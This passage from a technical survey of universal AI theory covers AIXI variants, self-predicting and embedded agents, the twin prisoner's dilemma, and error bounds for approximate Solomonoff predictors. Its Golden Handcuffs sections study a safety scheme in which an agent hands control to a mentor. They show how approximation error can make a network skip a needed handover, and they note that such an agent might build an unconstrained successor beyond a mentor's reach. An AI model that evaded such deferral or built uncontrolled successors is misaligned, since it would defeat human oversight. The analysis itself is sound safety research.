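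In their test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and the percept is a copy of its choice. One of AIXI's hypotheses is exactly this rule, so AIXI's total error is bounded for every sequence of actions. Joint AIXI has no such bound. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that, for some sequence of actions, the probability $\xi_U$ assigns to the correct copy falls short of 1 by a fixed amount infinitely often.

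This happens because a joint hypothesis must predict actions as well as percepts. The hypothesis "toss a fair coin for each action, then copy it" has positive weight in $\xi_U$, but it incurs one bit of log loss on every action. Other hypotheses can overtake it by predicting the actions better, even if they predict the percepts worse.

Because $\xi_U$ is only a semimeasure, its probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than one, so Wyeth and Hutter normalise them by dividing by their sum. They prove that in any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, the probability that the normalised mixture assigns to the actual percept approaches 1, whatever the actions are.

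Together, the two results show that the probability $\xi_U$ gives to the correct copy does not converge to 1 in the copying environment because $\xi_U$ keeps giving some probability to the history ending. Suppose $\xi_U$ gives the correct copy a probability of 0.6 and the wrong bit 0.01. The remaining 0.39 is the probability that the history ends there. Normalisation conditions on there being another percept, which raises the correct copy's probability to about 0.98. Since this normalised probability approaches 1, the wrong bit's probability must approach 0, so the persistent shortfall comes from the probability of the history ending.

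Even after the repair, joint AIXI has a weaker guarantee than AIXI, whose total error is bounded in both random and deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the normalised result extends to random environments, but the question is still open.

It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the damaging actions itself. The adversary's sequence can't be computable, but if the reward in the copying environment is the bit itself, an agent that settles on always choosing 1 produces a computable history, which the mixture learns to predict. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

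They also mention a different mixture that avoids the failure. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by discarding its forecasts of actions, then mixes the environments. Each weight depends only on how well the hypothesis predicted percepts, and the resulting mixture dominates AIXI's own. But the agent no longer updates the weights on its own actions, and learning from those actions was a large part of the reason for predicting them.

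Another weakness of Joint AIXI is that it plans as if it will take the best action at every future step, even if its mixture correctly predicts that it will misbehave in a contaminated room.

### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes Self-AIXI, an agent that uses predictions of its own actions when it plans. AIXI searches through every possible future and starts again after each percept. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero avoid some of this work by training a network to predict the moves their search selects, then starting the next search from those predictions. Self-AIXI is an idealised version of this method.

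It has two separate mixtures. One, $\xi$, covers environments $\nu$ with weights $w$, and learns only from percepts. The other, $\zeta$, covers policies $\pi$ with weights $\omega$, and learns only from the agent's actions. Let $Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$ be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. Self-AIXI chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a).$$

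The agent optimises only its next action and assumes that it will afterwards behave as $\zeta$ predicts. $Q$ includes all later rewards, so the agent isn't short-sighted.

Suppose a cabinet yields a reward of 1 if the agent turns a key and then pulls a handle, and leaving the cabinet alone yields 0.3. At first, $\zeta$ assigns a 50% probability to the agent pulling the handle after turning the key, so turning the key is worth 0.5. The agent turns the key, compares its options again, and pulls the handle. After enough repetitions, $\zeta$ assigns the pull a probability near 1, so turning the key is worth nearly 1. Once AIXI had learned how the cabinet works, it would give turning the key this value immediately by planning both steps.

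Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two conditions. The first is a grain of truth for the agent itself, meaning that its own policy $\pi_S$ must be one of the policies in $\zeta$. They leave the choice of a suitable policy class to future work. Wyeth and colleagues and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently point out that reflective oracles provide one.

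The second condition, which Catt and colleagues call being *sensible off-policy*, concerns actions the agent wouldn't take. It limits how much the gap between the agent's prospects and the best possible ones can grow after a bad action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected gap after the least favourable action must be less than about 11% larger than after the agent's own action. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth calls it inscrutable and argues that it essentially assumes the conclusion.

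Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in a small test with five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

### Sink or swim

Wyeth uses an example suggested by the forum user Diffractor to illustrate the problem. An agent wants to move from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown, which it considers much worse than staying put. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

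Suppose that reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.6 and drowning is worth 0. If $\zeta$ assigns a probability of 0.5 to swimming after a jump, jumping has an expected value of 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the agent stays. If it did jump, it would swim, because in the water it would compare swimming with sinking and choose to swim. But it never jumps, so $\zeta$ gets no data on what it does in the water, and the probability remains at 0.5. The agent with the cabinet started with the same doubt and overcame it only because its alternative was worth less than 0.5.

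AIXI would jump, because its planner also picks the best action in the water. This confidence helps AIXI here but sends it back into the contaminated rooms. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off. An agent that assumes it will control its future actions can't learn that something interferes with them, but one that predicts them may distrust itself for no good reason.

Random exploration can remove the unfounded distrust. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, modify Self-AIXI so that it takes a random action a small fraction of the time. They prove that the modified agent eventually comes within some $\varepsilon$ of optimal performance, where $\varepsilon$ depends on the exploration rate. The proof still assumes that the agent's policy is in its own class, but it doesn't assume the off-policy condition. On the island, a random action eventually makes the agent jump, and it usually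 swims. If it explores 2% of the time and has two actions, it has a 1% chance of sinking at its first decision in the water. The guarantee still holds if it sinks, since no policy can do better once the agent has drowned.

Kim and Lee mainly study another agent, *AIQI*, which models neither its environment nor its policy. For each possible action, it directly predicts its own *return*, the discounted sum of its future rewards, and it usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. A return over $H$ steps isn't known until those steps are over, so AIQI inserts past returns into its history only at intervals of at least $H$ steps, and several predictors take turns. AIQI can still fall outside its own hypotheses, because its returns depend on its future actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee solve this with a reflective oracle and prove that AIQI eventually stays within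 $\varepsilon$ of the best possible performance in every environment of its class. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can meet this standard for every $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. But unlike AIXI, AIQI can fail when it learns from a history that another policy produced, because it then predicts that policy's returns instead of its own.

### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth's proposal, *self-reflective AIXI*, combines joint AIXI's single mixture with Self-AIXI's one-step planning. Its hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, so they include its own policy. This removes the reason to treat its actions as an adversary's, and its predictions of both actions and percepts converge on-policy.

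The agent can also learn that its hardware sometimes corrupts its actions, because its self-model predicts what it will actually do. If a fault replaces some of its actions at random, the agent accounts for that when it estimates the value of entering a dangerous room. It does not correct for a fault that always swaps left and right, because it judges "left" by what happened after the history recorded a left turn. When it wants to go left, it outputs "left" and goes right every time. Hardened AIXI, which recalculates its intended actions, would learn to output the opposite direction. Wyeth finds the self-predicting agent's failure acceptable, since he thinks a decision theory should determine which action an agent wants to take if it has control.

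With a reflective oracle, it makes surprisingly little difference whether the agent's beliefs are joint or separate. Let $\rho$ be the joint mixture and $\xi^\zeta$ the distribution that results from combining separate mixtures over environments and policies. A program can use $\zeta$ for the actions and $\xi$ for the percepts, so $\xi^\zeta$ is one of the hypotheses in $\rho$. In the other direction, a program can take $\rho$'s forecasts of the actions as a policy and its forecasts of the percepts as an environment. Each mixture therefore dominates the other:

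$$c_1\,\xi^\zeta(h)\;\le\;\rho(h)\;\le\;\frac{1}{c_2}\,\xi^\zeta(h)$$

for every history $h$, with fixed positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. If both constants were $2^{-20}$, neither mixture could ever get more than 20 bits ahead of the other in total log loss. Wyeth concludes that the choice between joint and separate beliefs is essentially an inductive bias: an agent that starts with separate beliefs can approximately learn that it is embedded, and one that starts with joint beliefs can learn that it isn't.

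The argument requires splitting a joint hypothesis into two conditional forecasts. It fails for ordinary joint AIXI because each forecast is a ratio, and a ratio of two lower semicomputable quantities needn't be lower semicomputable. A program with a reflective oracle can compute the conditional probabilities directly. Even then, the equivalence concerns whole histories, so the two mixtures can still disagree sharply about what would follow an action the agent almost never takes.

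Wyeth also tried to prove that self-trust is enough for good behaviour. He claimed that an agent in a deterministic environment is nearly optimal if it gives a high enough probability to the hypothesis that it is in that environment and follows its own decision rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take, which invalidates a step in the proof.

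The islands show how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of a hypothesis that describes the islands correctly and predicts that the agent will follow its own rule, which is to stay ashore. The other 1% is spread over hypotheses in which it jumps at some point and drowns. To evaluate jumping, the agent conditions on having jumped. This rules out the 99% hypothesis and leaves only those in which it drowns. The agent therefore stays ashore, as the 99% hypothesis predicted. Its performance is 0.4 below the best possible, and raising its confidence to 99.9% wouldn't help.

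Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might allow a repair, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Kim and Lee's proof doesn't establish the theorem, because their agent has separate beliefs and gets its guarantee from random exploration.

Another open question is what happens if the agent reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of its next action. It can still condition on the alternatives without dividing by zero, because its mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. But its forecasts for those alternatives may depend on hypotheses that previously had almost no weight.

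### Functional similarity

An agent with joint beliefs can learn about other agents from its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops this idea for *embedded Bayesian agents*. Each of their hypotheses is a *universe* $\lambda$, which combines a policy $\pi$ for the agent with an environment $\nu$ that may contain other agents. The agent updates its weights on these universes after every action as well as every percept.

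The agent's policy can carry information about the environment if the two have something in common. For example, several AI systems may run the same base model, or two agents may have found the same solution to the same task independently. The paper measures this *functional similarity* by comparing the prior weight of a universe with the weight it would have if policy and environment were independent:

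$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

Suppose, for example, that the agent and one other player each either always cooperate or always defect. The agent gives a weight of 0.4 to each of the two universes where their policies match, and 0.1 to each of the two where they differ. Each policy then has a total weight of 0.5 for each player, so if the policies were independent, every universe would have a weight of 0.25. The similarity is $\log_2 1.6\approx0.68$ bits in the matching universes and $\log_2 0.4\approx-1.32$ bits in the others. The weighted average, about 0.28 bits, is the mutual information between the two policies, which is how much information the agent gains about one policy by learning the other.

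If the similarity is zero in every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs. The measure captures any kind of coupling, not just similarity, since a prior could also link the agent to another player who always does the opposite. Coupling can help prediction. The total log loss in a universe is at most $\log_2(1/w(\lambda))$ bits with joint beliefs and at most $\log_2\bigl(1/(w(\pi)w(\nu))\bigr)$ bits with separate ones, and these bounds differ by exactly $S(\lambda)$. Because they are only upper bounds, a high similarity doesn't guarantee better forecasts in a particular universe. On average under the prior, however, joint beliefs never predict worse than separate ones.

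*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also reports a theorem that, under a Solomonoff prior, the mutual information between an agent and its environment is always positive, because universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions. Two unrelated policies of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe together, but two copies of the same 1,000-bit policy take only slightly more than 1,000.

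This is compatible with Wyeth's claim that joint and separate beliefs are nearly equivalent. A constant factor makes little difference to predictions over a long history, but it can determine what an agent does when it meets a copy of itself.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

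Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to the other player making the same choice, whichever choice that is. An agent that treats its action as evidence calculates

$$V(\text{cooperate})=3p,\qquad V(\text{defect})=p+5(1-p)=5-4p.$$

Cooperating is better if $3p>5-4p$, or $p>5/7\approx0.71$. In the example above, the players' policies match with probability $p=0.8$, so cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. At $p=0.7$, the values are 2.1 and 2.2, so the agent defects. If the agent is certain that the other player is a copy, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1.

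A causal decision theorist would reply that this calculation confuses evidence with effects, because neither player can influence the other. If the other player cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $5q+(1-q)=1+4q$. Defecting is therefore better by $1+q$ whatever $q$ is, even when the other player is a copy. Cooperating gives an agent good news about its copy, just as not petting the kitten gives it good news about the parasite, but neither action causes the good news. Two cooperating twins do earn more than two defecting ones, but only because each has a cooperative opponent, and either would have earned 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

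The evidential side can answer that the payoff of 5 can't be obtained. Two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same inputs produce the same output, so one can't defect while the other cooperates. The two sides may agree on every probability and still disagree about what to hold fixed when the agent considers acting differently. The causal side holds the other player's action fixed, while the evidential side holds fixed the fact that both players run the same program.

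*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* favours evidential reasoning because it gives agents new ways to cooperate and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions. Neither reason would persuade a causal decision theorist. The first assumes that cooperation in such cases is a success, which is the point in dispute, and the second is about what is easy to build.

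### Learning that the other player is a copy

The agents don't need to know in advance that they are copies. In one example from the paper, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round. The payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Each agent initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy and $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over policies.

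Let $m$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have made the moves seen so far. If the players are copies, one draw explains both players' moves, so the history has probability $m$. If they are independent, it takes two matching draws, with probability $m^2$. The probability that the other player is a copy is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha m}{\alpha m+(1-\alpha)m^2}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m}.$$

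With these payoffs, cooperating is better once this probability exceeds one half. The table follows an example with $\alpha=0.2$ and invented values of $m$.

| Round | $m$ before the round | Probability of a copy | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | defect |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | defect |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.56 | cooperate |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.83 | cooperate |

The agents always make the same move because they have the same beliefs and break ties the same way. Each matching round makes coincidence a less likely explanation, and they cooperate in every round from round 4 on.

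A lower starting probability can prevent this. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and the prior over policies assigns 15% to policies that defect as long as the other player does. While both players defect, $m$ never falls below 0.15, because two independent defectors would produce the same history as two copies. The probability of a copy therefore approaches only 0.43, and the agents defect forever. Whether two copies of the same program end up with 2 or 1 per round thus depends on a prior belief that no amount of this experience can correct. The paper argues that a simplicity prior favours a high $\alpha$, since a universe with two identical agents has a much shorter description.

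### Beliefs that are never tested

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both examples of a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict how the game will go. These beliefs can include a link between the agent's actions and the other players'. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that embedded Bayesian agents in a repeated game come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if they see every move, know their own payoffs, each have a grain of truth, and give every possible history a positive probability. If each agent's beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about the others, the result is approximately a Nash equilibrium, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

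The beliefs only have to be right about what actually happens. Once two agents always cooperate, they never find out what would follow a defection. In the limit, an agent gives its own defection probability zero, so its forecast of the other player's reply to a defection is zero divided by zero. The paper defines this forecast using a sequence of models in which defection has a small probability $\epsilon$ that shrinks towards zero. Suppose every model in the sequence gives probability $1-\epsilon$ to mutual cooperation and $\epsilon$ to mutual defection. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent expects to get 1 if it defects and 3 if it cooperates, so it cooperates. If the models instead give probability $\epsilon$ to the outcome in which it defects alone, the agent expects to get 5 from defecting, so it defects. Both sequences converge to the same forecast, that both players cooperate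 with probability 1.

Two unrelated agents could therefore each believe that the other is a copy, and cooperate forever without seeing any evidence that they are wrong. To judge whether their behaviour is optimal, an outsider needs an independent standard for what would have happened if they had acted differently. The paper's *embedded equilibrium* supplies one by giving all the players the same distribution over the ways their policies might depend on each other. This distribution might reflect genetic kinship, or a designer's decision to make an agent play against itself. Mutual cooperation in a single round is an embedded equilibrium only for some distributions.

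When the agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, they can, like other Bayesian agents, keep to a poor routine forever because they expect any departure from it to be disastrous. Predicting their own actions does not by itself prevent this, because an embedded Bayesian agent whose beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about its environment makes the same choices as an agent without a self-model.

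## What can be proved about approximations of a universal predictor

No computer can run AIXI or a reflective oracle, but a trained network is an ordinary finite program, which changes the problem of self-reference. Solomonoff's class contains every computable world, so it includes worlds that contain the network, even those that also contain copies of it or react to its forecasts. The ideal mixture would learn to predict all of these worlds, but the network only approximates the mixture, and the approximation may be poor in these same worlds.

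### The diagonal argument against a finite program

Suppose someone connects a trained network with fixed parameters to the hostile box, which reads each forecast and prints the less likely bit. The network's forecasts are computable, so the box's output is computable too, and the ideal mixture contains a hypothesis that predicts it with certainty. But the network never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. If its forecasts depend only on the last $k$ bits, the box's output eventually repeats a cycle forever, and the network still doesn't learn the pattern.

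Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, derives a lower bound from this argument. The box in the proof works from a forecast that is accurate to within 1/8, so the network gives each printed bit a probability of at most 5/8. It therefore gives the first $H$ bits a probability of at most $(5/8)^H$, while the mixture always gives them at least the weight $w$ of the box's world. On sequences drawn from the mixture, the network's average log loss must then exceed the mixture's by at least

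$$wH\log_2\tfrac85-1$$

bits. This grows without limit as $H$ increases, so no single computable predictor stays within a fixed distance of the mixture at every length.

The growth can be very slow. If the box's world has weight $2^{-40}$, the bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, until the sequences are about 1.6 trillion bits long. The argument also allows a different predictor for each length, or one that does well in a restricted class of worlds.

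### A dilemma for computable approximations

Defenders of Solomonoff induction have standard answers to two objections. The first is that its forecasts depend on the choice of universal machine, and they reply that the mixtures for any two machines converge as the data accumulate. The second is that the mixture is uncomputable, and they reply that computable approximations exist.

The diagonal argument shows that these replies conflict. Every computable approximation assigns probability zero to the infinite sequence its adversary would produce, but another approximation may assign that sequence positive probability. The second is then not absolutely continuous with respect to the first, so convergence is not guaranteed. The second must also assign positive probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement, even though both receive the same evidence.

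The defenders can keep universal convergence and accept that nobody can use the predictor, or they can use an approximation and accept that the choice of machine may affect its predictions forever. They could restore convergence by admitting only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but this would exclude some computable worlds in advance, which the universal mixture was supposed to avoid. They could also say that the approximation only estimates an agent's real, incomputable beliefs, but it is unclear how a physical agent could have such beliefs if everything it does follows from the approximation.

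The dilemma is about the infinite long run, but someone who wants to use a trained network also needs to know how large its errors can be and in which worlds.

### Small training error and rare worlds

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a network that almost reaches the lowest possible log loss, which only the mixture itself attains. Let $\eta$ be the network's excess loss in bits, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture and added up over each whole sequence. In a world of weight $w$, the network's total expected squared error is at most about

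$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The first term is the same as in the ideal mixture's guarantee, up to a constant, and the approximation adds the second. In a universal mixture, a world with description length $K$ has a weight of roughly $2^{-K}$, so the bound is of order $K+\eta\,2^K$. The table shows the two terms for an $\eta$ of one millionth of a bit, leaving out constant factors.

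| Description length $K$ | First term, $K$ | Second term, $\eta\,2^K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10 | 0.001 |
| 20 bits | 20 | 1 |
| 30 bits | 30 | 1,100 |
| 40 bits | 40 | 1.1 million |

The second term grows fast because training rarely samples complicated worlds. A world with weight $2^{-40}$ supplies about one training sequence in a trillion, so even a huge error on that world barely affects the average loss.

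Li and Teng show that the second term is unavoidable by constructing a bad predictor. They choose a string that one particular world always begins with, but to which the mixture gives a very low probability $q$. After this string, they replace the mixture's next $N$ forecasts for that world with fair coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most $q$ bits to the average loss, so they can replace about $\eta/q$ forecasts while adding no more than $\eta$ bits in total. If $q$ is $2^{-40}$ and $\eta$ is one millionth of a bit, they can replace 1.1 million forecasts in a row. In a deterministic world, each toss adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about 550,000.

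Li and Teng prove that infinitely many computable worlds in the universal mixture allow errors of this order. But the bad predictor is different for each world, so the theorem doesn't imply that any actual network makes such errors, only that a small $\eta$ can't rule them out. The bound is also uninformative for sequences shorter than 550,000 steps, because the squared error at one step is never more than 2 and the total can't reach 1.1 million any sooner. The results are new, and Li and Teng state that they used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked and revised.

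### Average error

If worlds are weighted as they were in training, approximation increases the average error very little. Li and Teng prove that replacing the mixture with the network adds at most $\eta\ln2$ to the average squared error, which is less than one millionth in the example. The bad predictor also satisfies this bound. Its error of 550,000 occurs in a world with weight at most $2^{-40}$, so it adds at most about half a millionth to the average. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain how language models can do well on broad benchmarks and still fail badly on rare tasks.

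The average error can grow if the network is later used in a different mix of worlds. If no world becomes more than $C$ times as likely as it was in training, the extra error is of order $\log C+C\eta$. Changing the universal machine can change the mix in this way. If description lengths on two machines differ by at most $c$ bits, a network trained on one machine's mixture and tested on the other's has an extra error of order $c+4^c\eta$. With the same $\eta$ as before, the second term is about 1 for $c=10$ and about 1.1 million for $c=20$.

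The formula also suggests giving important worlds a larger share of the training data. If a family of worlds makes up a share $\lambda$ of the data, the network's average extra error on that family is of order $\log(1/\lambda)+\eta/\lambda$. Raising the share from one in a trillion to 1% reduces $\eta/\lambda$ from a million to 0.0001, provided that training still reaches the same $\eta$. But this is again an average, so the network can still do badly in a rare world in the family.

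Li and Teng also consider training on the square of the log loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The added error from approximation then grows only with the square root of $1/w$. However, $\eta$ now measures the excess in a different quantity, and the bound gains a term that rises slowly with sequence length.

### When an agent chooses its own data

The predictor in these results only watches, whereas an agent's actions determine which histories it has to predict. Suwandi extends the analysis to agents that act for a fixed number of steps. One policy chooses the actions in the training data, and the agent may follow another policy afterwards. The new quantity is a *coverage factor* $\kappa$, the largest ratio between how often the agent's policy and the training policy reach the same history and action. If the agent always takes an action that appeared in 1% of training episodes,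 $\kappa$ is 100. The error bound is then of order

$$K+\kappa\,\eta\,2^K,$$

so a rare action can multiply the price of a rare world.

How much the error in training can grow after deployment depends on what the agent has already seen. Suppose one training house in 1,000 has a faulty boiler, and the robot opened the boiler hatch in one training episode in 100. The deployed robot always opens it. If the faulty boiler has looked like any other so far, the robot's next forecast draws on all the training episodes with an open hatch, and the error can grow by a factor of 100. If a warning light has already revealed the fault, the factor can be 100,000, because only one training episode in 100,000 contained both the light and the open hatch. It makes no difference whether the light came on before or after the robot opened the hatch, since all later forecasts depend on the rare combination.

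Suwandi proves that this compounding can't be avoided in general. Even with one fixed universal mixture and one fixed pair of simple policies, infinitely many computable worlds allow an extra error of order $\kappa\,\eta\,2^K$. In each of these worlds, even a computable predictor can have an error this large. Averaging over worlds removes the factor $2^K$ but leaves $\kappa$, so more training tasks don't make up for actions that the training policy rarely took.

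### Planning towards the errors

Planning can make poor coverage worse because a planner looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward, including those whose reward the model overestimates. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes 20 binary choices and then receives a reward of 0 or 1. After 20 zeros, the chance of a reward of 1 is 1/4, but the model predicts 3/4. After any other sequence, the chance is 1/2, and the model is right. Random training behaviour produces 20 zeros about once in a million episodes, so $\eta$ is only about 0.8 millionths of a bit. The planner picks 20 zeros every time and gets 1/4 less expected reward than any other sequence would give.

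Low error also does not rule out missed opportunities, such as the right button that AIXI never pressed. If the training policy never tried an action, $\eta$ can be zero no matter how wrong the model's predictions for that action are.

Suwandi's guarantee for planning allows for a small risk of entering poorly covered territory. Suppose the total reward lies between 0 and 1. For any $c\geq1$, let $\delta(c)$ be the probability that a policy reaches a history and action that it visits more than $c$ times as often as the training policy did. The model's estimate of that policy's value is then wrong by at most

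$$\delta(c)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln2}{2}\,c\,\eta}.$$

If $\eta$ is one millionth of a bit, $c$ is 1,000 and $\delta(c)$ is 1%, the error is at most about 0.029. Suwandi bounds the planner's total loss by adding the error for the policy it chose, the error for the best policy and any loss from imperfect planning. With the same numbers for both policies and perfect planning, the bound is about 0.057.

The comparison is with the best policy under the ideal mixture, not with an agent that knows the true world. A tiny change in predicted values can make the planner choose another policy that is equally good on average but much worse in the true world.

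### Training on whole transcripts

These guarantees assume that the network is good at predicting how the environment *responds* to actions. A language model trained on transcripts learns to predict actions and responses together, and Suwandi warns that this alone does not show that the assumption holds. One reason for caution is that joint AIXI fails in the copying environment. Another is that the person acting in the transcripts may have known something that is not in the transcripts.

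Suppose, for example, that only the left button gives a reward in half of all worlds, and only the right one does in the other half. A demonstrator knows which kind of world it is in and always presses the rewarded button. Every press in the transcripts is followed by a reward, so a network with the lowest possible loss predicts a reward after either button. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in, and picks a button using this network, gets a reward only half the time, because its choice, unlike the demonstrator's, is not evidence about the world.

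A low training loss doesn't determine the excess $\eta$, because the loss also includes the unavoidable randomness of the data. If the network's memory is too short, no amount of training can reduce $\eta$ below some positive minimum. For example, if a sequence repeats the result of a fair coin toss after the first toss has left the network's context window, the network incurs a full bit of excess loss on the repetition.

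### Golden Handcuffs

Some proposals for safe agents rely on the forecasts of an ideal mixture, which makes approximation error a safety problem. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a variant of AIXI that hands control to a trusted mentor when it expects trouble. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a very negative reward of $-L$. Once the agent is used to high rewards, trying something new can improve them only slightly but, under its prior, could lead to $-L$.

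The method turns the anvil criticism of AIXI into a safety device. Before an anvil lands, no experience can rule out a hypothesis in which the landing ends everything, and Golden Handcuffs relies on hypotheses of this kind. For any event that a short program can recognise, the prior includes a world that behaves as usual until the event and then gives $-L$ forever. If this hypothesis has probability $p$ when the event occurs, the agent's expected value is at most

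$$1-(L+1)\,p.$$

A mentor takes over whenever the expected value is $-1$ or less. If $p$ is $2^{-20}$, an $L$ of about 2.1 million is enough for this to happen. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is large enough relative to an event's description length, the agent's own planning never triggers that event before a mentor has. If no mentor has ever dropped an anvil on the computer, the agent won't choose to drop one either, although it still has no hypothesis in which the computer produces its choices. But the theorem doesn't cover radiation that changes the action after the agent has chosen it.

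The agent also learns from mentors by handing them control at random, less and less often. In all but a vanishing fraction of steps, its prospects become at least about as good as its best mentor's. The expected number of safety interventions is finite, but with this $L$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 100-bit world, the bound on it is about 14.5 billion.

Ebtekar and Cohen list several other limits. The agent isn't computable. It can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything that no mentor could. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

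### Handing over control with an imperfect predictor

An agent that uses an approximate predictor can defer to a mentor at different times than the ideal agent would. Suwandi studies this in a simplified version with a finite horizon and total rewards between $-L$ and 1. Let $b$ be Suwandi's bound on how much the network's probability for any event can differ from the mixture's, under any policy. The network's estimate of the agent's value can then be wrong by up to $(L+1)b$. The network is guaranteed to make the same decision as the ideal agent only if the ideal value is more than $(L+1)b$ from the threshold.

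This requirement is severe with the numbers above, because the threshold is $-1$ and the highest possible value is 1, so the agent's value can exceed the threshold by at most 2. With $L$ at 2.1 million, $b$ has to be below about one in a million. Suwandi's formula then requires an $\eta$ below about 2.6 trillionths of a bit, even if the training data cover every policy perfectly. A designer could raise the threshold by $(L+1)b$ so that the network always defers when the ideal agent would, but if this raises the threshold by 2 or more, the agent defers all the time.

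A network can miss a necessary handover with almost no increase in its training loss. Suppose it gives the disaster half the probability that the mixture gives it. With $p=2^{-20}$, this adds less than 0.3 millionths of a bit to the log loss, even if the situation arises in every training episode. But halving the probability raises the expected value from $-1$ to 0, so the mentor doesn't take over. In practice the situation would be rare, which makes the average increase in loss even smaller. Suwandi shows that after a history that occurs in one training episode in a million, the network's excess loss can be a million times the average.

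Even if the network and the ideal agent always defer at the same times, they may act differently when they don't defer. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and a different action succeeds in each. Both agents expect a reward of about 1/2, so neither defers. If a tiny error makes the network choose a different action from the ideal agent, the network fails every time in the world where the ideal agent always succeeds. This doesn't contradict Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, which covers only the exact agent.

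### Worlds that contain a copy of the network

Neither Li and Teng nor Suwandi applies these bounds to a world that contains a copy of the network, so the following is an inference. Listing a network's billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits. If the world has no shorter description, $\eta\,2^K$ is so large that the worst-case guarantee is vacuous.

A training recipe might describe a network much more briefly than a list of its parameters, because the training code, the random seed and a program that generates the data together determine the finished network. But with an $\eta$ of one millionth of a bit, the second term already exceeds a million for a 40-bit recipe, and any realistic recipe is longer. If the training data are human-written text, the recipe must also include that text, which may be longer than the parameters.

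The network may still predict its copy well if the copy's behaviour is simple, as when two copies of AIXI settle into defecting. Real training data also needn't follow Solomonoff's weights. If 1% of the training episodes contained the copy, the bound would depend on that 1% rather than on the length of the copy's description. But the training data can only contain earlier versions of the network, which may behave differently from the finished one.

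A copy of an embedded agent adds little to the description of the world, because one description of the policy covers both players. Suwandi's model keeps the agent's policy separate from the environment, so the environment's description must include the copy in full.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents its idealised agents, which can form consistent predictions of one another, as a possible gold standard for learning among other agents. Their convergence depends on a grain of truth, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. In the hostile box's world, a fixed network can't have a grain of truth, because the probability it gives to the box's output shrinks towards zero. It may well also lack one among other networks like itself, but none of these theorems proves that.

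## Experiments with sequence models used as agents

Error bounds don't determine how a particular network behaves. Researchers have tested approximations of universal agents since before large language models existed, but few of their experiments required an agent to predict itself or another learner.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

Joel Veness and colleagues published the first practical approximation of AIXI in 2011, in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. Their agent replaces AIXI's universal mixture with a mixture of *context trees*, simple models that predict the next bit from the last few bits of the history. The Context Tree Weighting algorithm averages over all such trees up to a fixed depth without listing them. To choose an action, the agent samples possible futures from the mixture rather than searching them all, and concentrates on the actions that look promising.

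The agent started without knowing the rules and learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, a tiny form of poker and several mazes, reaching nearly optimal play in most of them. It also improved at a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the board, but stayed well short of optimal. Its opponents followed fixed strategies. For example, the rock-paper-scissors opponent repeated rock whenever rock had just won and otherwise played at random, which is the kind of rule a context tree can represent.

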